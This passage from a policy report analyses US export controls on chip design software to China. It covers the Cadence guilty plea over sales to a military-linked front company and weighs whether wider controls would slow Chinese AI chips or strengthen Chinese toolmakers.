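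Some of these employees hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff. The account's sales executive had a strong financial motive, since commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of that person's pay in 2020. For three more senior employees the share was under 1.5 per cent, so commissions are a weaker explanation for their conduct. Through 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer responsible for its compliance programme.

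The plea agreement covers 56 illegal exports worth $45.3 million, though the Justice Department's press release gives the number as 59. The 56 were made up of 17 software sales, 7 design IP sales, 10 hardware sales and 22 hardware loans. More than half therefore involved physical machines, which someone had to ship and install.

Cadence's compliance staff discovered the link in 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to review accounts in China. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses and evidence that Cadence hardware was on the campus. Cadence ended the relationship on 10 September 2020.

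Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that had worked with the university. In October, the head of CSCC wrote to a Cadence executive to complain about the suspension, saying that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", the Chinese name for Phytium. Other senior executives also received the message. Phytium signed a certificate promising not to let listed organisations use the tools, and Cadence kept transferring software and design IP to it until February 2021. BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records that month. Cadence halted business with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before BIS added it to the Entity List.

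In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls, with criminal penalties of a $72.5 million fine and $45.3 million in forfeiture. BIS (2025) imposed a separate penalty of $95 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was $140.6 million, about three times the value of the exports. The terms also included three years' probation and, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), two audits of the compliance programme.

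The Justice Department set Cadence's fine 20 per cent below the legal maximum. Cadence had not reported itself and received only partial credit for cooperation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported that the German company Bosch later avoided prosecution over exports to Huawei by cooperating and agreeing to pay $36 million. The difference gives a vendor that finds a suspicious account a good reason to report it.

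The plea agreement required a federal judge's approval. The department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), was last updated that September and lists no sentencing. Cadence paid the full $140.6 million in the same quarter. Its 2026 filing describes the matter as resolved, with audit and compliance duties continuing.

### How a software sale can be policed

Vendors can deliver design software without going through customs, so enforcement depends heavily on their own records. Cadence exposed CSCC by searching public records for the company and comparing email addresses and installation sites, which it could have done in 2015. Phytium was harder to catch this way because it was a real company with verifiable addresses and gave all the right assurances. Catching it required Cadence to consider what its own staff already knew about the people behind the account.

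Download records are useful evidence, but mostly after the software has been downloaded. Prosecutors were able to show that people with Phytium email addresses had downloaded software sold to CSCC. A careful front company would use neutral addresses and connect through a server outside China. If it bought only software, it would also not need technicians to visit a military campus.

Vendors can check customers again whenever a licence key comes up for renewal. Synopsys's contracts run for two to three and a half years, but it issues a new key each year, according to TrendForce. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, about 11 per cent of customers needed a new key during the 40 days of the 2025 block, and half would have needed one within six months. A vendor that discovers a customer is a front company can therefore disable most of that customer's tools within a year by withholding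 new keys, without access to the customer's computers.

This does not work against unlicensed copies altered to run without a key. People who use them get no updates, which may not matter much for an older manufacturing process but soon makes the tools unreliable for a new one. Piracy is therefore a bigger problem for a ban on all design software than for a control on the newest tools.

BIS has been slow to act even when the evidence was available. It warned Cadence about CSCC in an is-informed letter in November 2021, 14 months after Cadence had dropped the customer, and added CSCC's name to the Entity List only in June 2022. Four years and five months passed between the subpoena and the plea agreement. Evidence in China was especially hard to get. The records Cadence handed over came from outside the country, and prosecutors faulted the company for not obtaining some employees' messages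 or arranging interviews with certain staff in China.

### Would a country-wide rule have caught it?

The sales continued despite the university's listing because sales staff disguised the buyer and Cadence did too little to check. More compliance staff, yearly checks when license keys come up for renewal and faster listing of aliases would address that failure directly. The is-informed letter about CSCC relied on the same legal provision as the letters of May 2025, but it covered only one Chinese customer, a suspected front company.

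Under a country-wide requirement, Cadence would have had to apply for a licence to sell to CSCC, whatever name the customer used, and a BIS official might have noticed that CSCC did not appear in public records. But employees willing to mislead their own compliance department might have misled BIS as well, or supplied the university through a company outside China. BIS would also have had to review sales and renewals for every ordinary Chinese customer, which would have left less time for the suspicious ones.

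The case is also little evidence of how often ordinary Chinese customers pass tools to the military, because it concerns a single front company, to which exports averaged about $8 million a year. Other front companies may have escaped notice. To estimate how common the problem is, BIS could have vendors audit a random sample of their unlisted Chinese accounts, checking who downloads the software and where it runs. If many of those accounts were traced to military users, the case for a country-wide rule would be much stronger.

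## Would wider controls hold back China's AI chips or build up its own design software?

A country-wide licence requirement would hold back Chinese AI chips only if their designers needed American tools and no other constraint already limited them more. It would also push those designers towards Chinese toolmakers, which have few customers designing the most advanced chips.

### The case for a chokepoint

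Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, describes the ideal target for an export control as a product that the whole industry needs, that very few companies make, and that newcomers would struggle to copy. His example is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which took ASML and its suppliers most of two decades to develop. Without it, a foundry cannot make chips much more advanced than 7 nanometres. The US State Department's intelligence bureau supported the paper.

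Design software comes close to this ideal. In 2022 Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA took more than 75 per cent of world revenue, and no other firm covered the whole design flow for every type of chip. A Chinese designer who lost the American tools would need a substitute for each of the more than 40 steps in that flow. Kleinhans, citing a 2020 study that Cadence commissioned from the consultancy Compass Lexecon, reports that Empyrean, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had a complete flow only for analogue chips and hoped to offer one for leading-edge logic by 2030.

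A substitute tool also needs a foundry's PDK, and Kleinhans expected this to stop Chinese toolmakers below 14 nanometres. The US had just moved to freeze Chinese foundries at about that level, so the toolmakers would have had to work with TSMC or Samsung, which Washington could forbid. This part of the argument has weakened because SMIC has since made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. Chinese toolmakers now have a domestic partner for that generation, but not for the next one.

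Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul, both Republicans, urged the Commerce Department in a letter to designate all EDA software a "foundational technology", which would require vendors to get a licence for any sale to China. The department's own letters of May 2025 imposed something close to this for 40 days. Kleinhans thought a much narrower control, on tools for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), "would most likely be enough" to curb the progress of Chinese chip design. He expected no Chinese rival to offer tools for the full design flow within the decade.

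### Which AI chips would a wider rule reach?

Kleinhans was writing about the most advanced designs, but less advanced AI chips can also be useful. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, an October 2025 report for CSIS, Reinsch and Junusova name AI chips from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Iluvatar CoreX, and note that most such designs use 7-nanometre processes. These are FinFET chips, so the GAAFET control does not cover them.

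The end-use rule on advanced chips for Chinese factories already covers many sales of software for designing AI chips, provided the vendor knows of the use. For AI chips, a country-wide license requirement would mainly add coverage of designs to be made at foundries outside China and of sales where the vendor doesn't know the use. The second is a real gain, because a customer can load SMIC's process design kit without telling anyone. Most of the other sales the requirement would cover are for older or simpler chips that have little to do with AI.

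Wider controls would take almost nothing more from Huawei, China's best-known AI chip designer, which is already on the Entity List. According to Reinsch and Junusova, Huawei and its design arm HiSilicon had bought a large number of ten-year licences for tools that can handle designs down to 7 nanometres. If Huawei bought them shortly before US sanctions began in 2019, they will last until about 2029. Huawei gets no updates or technical support, so its copies fall further behind each year, but a foundry that wants its business can adapt a process design kit (PDK) to an old version of a tool. A wider rule would hurt Huawei mainly by making it harder to buy newer versions through front companies.

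Wider controls would mainly hurt AI chip designers that are not on the list. They would lose support immediately and lose their tools as their license keys expired, and few could build replacements as Huawei has tried to do. A wider rule could therefore leave Huawei with fewer competitors in China while doing little to hold back its own chips.

### Manufacturing is the tighter limit for now

In October 2024 a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, suggested that TSMC had made it, although TSMC is not allowed to supply Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, was suspected of acting as the go-between. The companies denied the allegations. If the finding is right, Huawei already had a working design and took a serious legal risk to get it manufactured.

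SMIC's 7-nanometre chips depend on multipatterning, in which each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. Better design software can help SMIC get more chips from its scarce wafers. If weaker tools made the layout of the same circuit 20 per cent larger, each wafer would hold about 17 per cent fewer chips (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83), and each chip would be more likely to contain a defect. That loss would hurt, but a shortage of lithography machines can keep a foundry from making the next generation of chips at all.

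Design tools could become the tighter limit if China finds a way around lithography. In May 2026 Huawei announced the Tau Scaling Law, an approach that aims to shorten the time signals take to cross a system instead of shrinking transistors. It stacks flat circuits into three-dimensional structures, and Huawei hopes to match 1.4-nanometre chips this way by 2031. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that Empyrean has released a tool for checking such designs and that Peking University has shown a prototype tool for creating them. The analysts Cao cites still expect progress to be difficult. Stacked circuits depend more on design software than flat chips do, because engineers have to work out heat, power and timing across all the layers at once. The December 2024 rule already requires a licence to sell anyone in China certain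 tools for combining several dies. If stacking works, keeping that control up to date would do more to slow China's progress on AI chips than requiring a licence for ordinary tools.

### Controls on foundries and machines

Washington has meanwhile tightened its controls on chip manufacturing. A foundry outside China must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless an approved or authorised company designed it or the foundry can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the effect of the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, and that it also applies to firms that package and test chips. The bureau is taking comments until 19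 January 2027.

The foundry rule covers much of what a country-wide software control would add for AI chips, since such a control would mainly target Chinese designers who want to use factories in Taiwan or South Korea. The foundry rule also works whether the designer used licensed, pirated or Chinese software. But it cannot stop SMIC from making the chip, and it depends on foundries finding out who their customers really are.

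A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten the limit on SMIC and other Chinese factories. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that lawmakers had been trying since July to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose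 approval the sponsors needed. The negotiators had already replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

Controls on machines are harder to arrange because the key suppliers are foreign. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Washington can restrict design software without its allies' agreement because all three leading vendors are based in the United States. A software control is therefore quicker to impose, as the 2025 letters showed, but that does not make it more effective against China, whose main shortage is of machines.

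### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Reinsch and Junusova argue the opposite in their CSIS report, saying that controls drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. The report's funders include Onto Innovation, the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials, and the ESD Alliance, the design software trade group within the industry body SEMI. Companies that sell to China have an obvious interest in this argument. Douglas Fuller's *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* had already attacked American policy on chipmaking equipment and design software in 2020.

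Reinsch and Junusova give several totals for the big three's current share of the Chinese market, from "nearly 70 percent" to "over 80 percent". Their figures for particular years are more useful.

| Year | Big three's share of China's market | Chinese firms' share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 6.24% | CSIS report |
| 2020 | – | 11.5% | CSIS report |
| 2021 | 90% | – | ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy, cited by CSIS |
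| 2022 | – | 12.5% | CSIS report, which also credits DigiTimes |
| 2023 | about 80% | – | ICwise, cited by CSIS |

These numbers do not fit together. If the big three had 90 per cent in 2021, all other firms shared 10 per cent, yet Chinese firms alone had 11.5 per cent the year before. The sources probably define the market differently, so the fall from 90 to 80 per cent may partly reflect that difference. Kleinhans used both 80 and 90 per cent as possible values for 2021.

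A rough calculation from company accounts makes it plausible that Chinese firms had around 10 per cent of China's market for chip design software. Three listed Chinese toolmakers, Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix, had combined revenue of about $141 million in 2021. Primarius earned about half of its $28 million abroad, which leaves at most $127 million from China. Kleinhans put the whole Chinese market at between $1.37 billion and $1.89 billion, so the three firms had between 7 and 9 per cent of it, and smaller Chinese firms would add to that.

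### Sanctions, subsidies or demand?

According to CSIS figures, Chinese firms gained 5.3 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and only one more by 2022. The GAAFET control took effect in October 2022, so it cannot explain the rise. US sanctions on Huawei are a more likely cause, because they began in 2019 and cut a very large customer off from its usual suppliers. The quick jump followed by slower growth is consistent with one big buyer switching part of its spending while most others kept their existing suppliers.

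Subsidies are hard to rule out as a cause, however. China's state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, invested in Empyrean in 2018, before the sanctions. The five-year plan for 2021–25 named design tools as an area for breakthroughs, and more than eight new toolmakers together raised almost $400 million in 2021. The sanctions probably made state and private investors more eager to invest, so the effects of sanctions and subsidies overlap.

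Growing demand explains less of Chinese toolmakers' gain in market share, because it also helped the American firms. The quarterly Chinese revenue of Synopsys and Cadence tripled between early 2017 and early 2022. Chinese toolmakers grew faster from a tiny base, mostly by winning new business. Demand may have helped them indirectly, because a new company making simple chips has no old scripts or habits tying it to Cadence. China had 3,243 chip design companies in 2022, 433 more than a year earlier.

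Knowing each Chinese toolmaker's sales to Huawei before and after 2019 would settle much of this question. If Huawei accounted for most of their growth, that would support the claim that cutting off a customer builds up local suppliers. It would not show that controlling a type of tool has the same effect.

### What the 2026 deals and prototypes add

Chinese toolmakers have kept filling gaps in their software. In November 2026 Empyrean planned to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in optimising digital logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). Empyrean's recent deals also cover verification, placement and routing (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). Empyrean was therefore still missing important parts of the design flow that AI chips need. It has been on the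 BIS Entity List since December 2024.

A former president of Synopsys China founded UniVista in 2021, and the company had raised more than $404 million by 2022. In August 2022, the British government blocked its purchase of the design software maker Pulsic on national security grounds.

On 24 November 2026, Huawei described a chain of Chinese design tools that it had linked and tested on a real chip project. One supplier, Phlexing, contributed software that calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires and checks whether power reaches every part of the chip. Phlexing's chairman called the chain the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Getting tools from different firms to work together is one of the hardest parts of building a complete set of design software, so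 the integration matters more than another single tool would. But Huawei's partners have not shown that the chain can handle a large 7-nanometre processor. Reinsch and Junusova reported in 2025 that Huawei claimed its own software could design chips at 14 nanometres and above.

### Would a ban speed them up?

A ban would move money to Chinese toolmakers. Cadence and Synopsys together earn roughly $1.67 billion a year in China. If Chinese firms captured a quarter of that and spent 35 per cent of it on research, they would spend an extra $146 million a year. That would raise the Chinese industry's research spending by more than half from the $270 million that Reinsch and Junusova estimate, compared with their figure of $4.6 billion worldwide. The $146 million is on the high side, because some of the American revenue comes from hardware and ready-made circuit blocks that Chinese software firms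 could not supply.

Money is probably not the main obstacle, though. The Big Fund raised over $47.5 billion for its third phase in 2024, and a small part of that would cover the difference. China had only about 4,500 people working on design software, out of 43,000 worldwide, and skilled programmers could earn more at internet companies. Chinese toolmakers also need demanding customers who will find faults in their tools, and foundries that will share data early. A ban would supply both, since Chinese chip designers would have no alternative to local tools and SMIC would want those designers to finish their chips.

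This effect would be strongest for older and simpler chips. Chinese tools already handle many of the design steps for these chips, and designers forced to switch would lose little. At 7 nanometres and below, designers would lose more by switching, and Chinese toolmakers would take longer to benefit. Most of the additional sales that a country-wide rule would stop are for the older and simpler chips. The rule would therefore give Chinese toolmakers many paying customers in the part of the market where American tools give Washington the least leverage.

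The Wire China reported that the 2025 block benefited Chinese developers of design software, but Cadence's Chinese revenue more than recovered in the following quarter, so few customers can have left permanently. Many have probably kept a Chinese tool in reserve since then, so a second ban would disrupt them less than the first.

Reinsch and Junusova rank shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement above lost customers as threats to the American design industry, even though the software vendors' trade group helped to fund their report. They also report that experts expect China to need at least another decade to produce leading tools. Empyrean has compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers "to build rockets".

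AI coding agents are a good reason to expect faster progress than these forecasts predict. A routing program suits them because its developers can automatically score each version on wire length, timing and broken layout rules. The public evidence so far, however, is about agents that use design tools rather than write them. Empyrean claims that agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). American vendors are using the same technology and have stronger tools to train it on. In October Cadence introduced a family of AI models that are trained on its own software and that customers can run wherever they choose, according to Hsiao's *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models* (2026).

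AI agents could shorten the time needed to program chip design software, but toolmakers would still need foundry data and a record of chips that worked. Chinese toolmakers would get both sooner if a ban forced Chinese chip designers to use their software.
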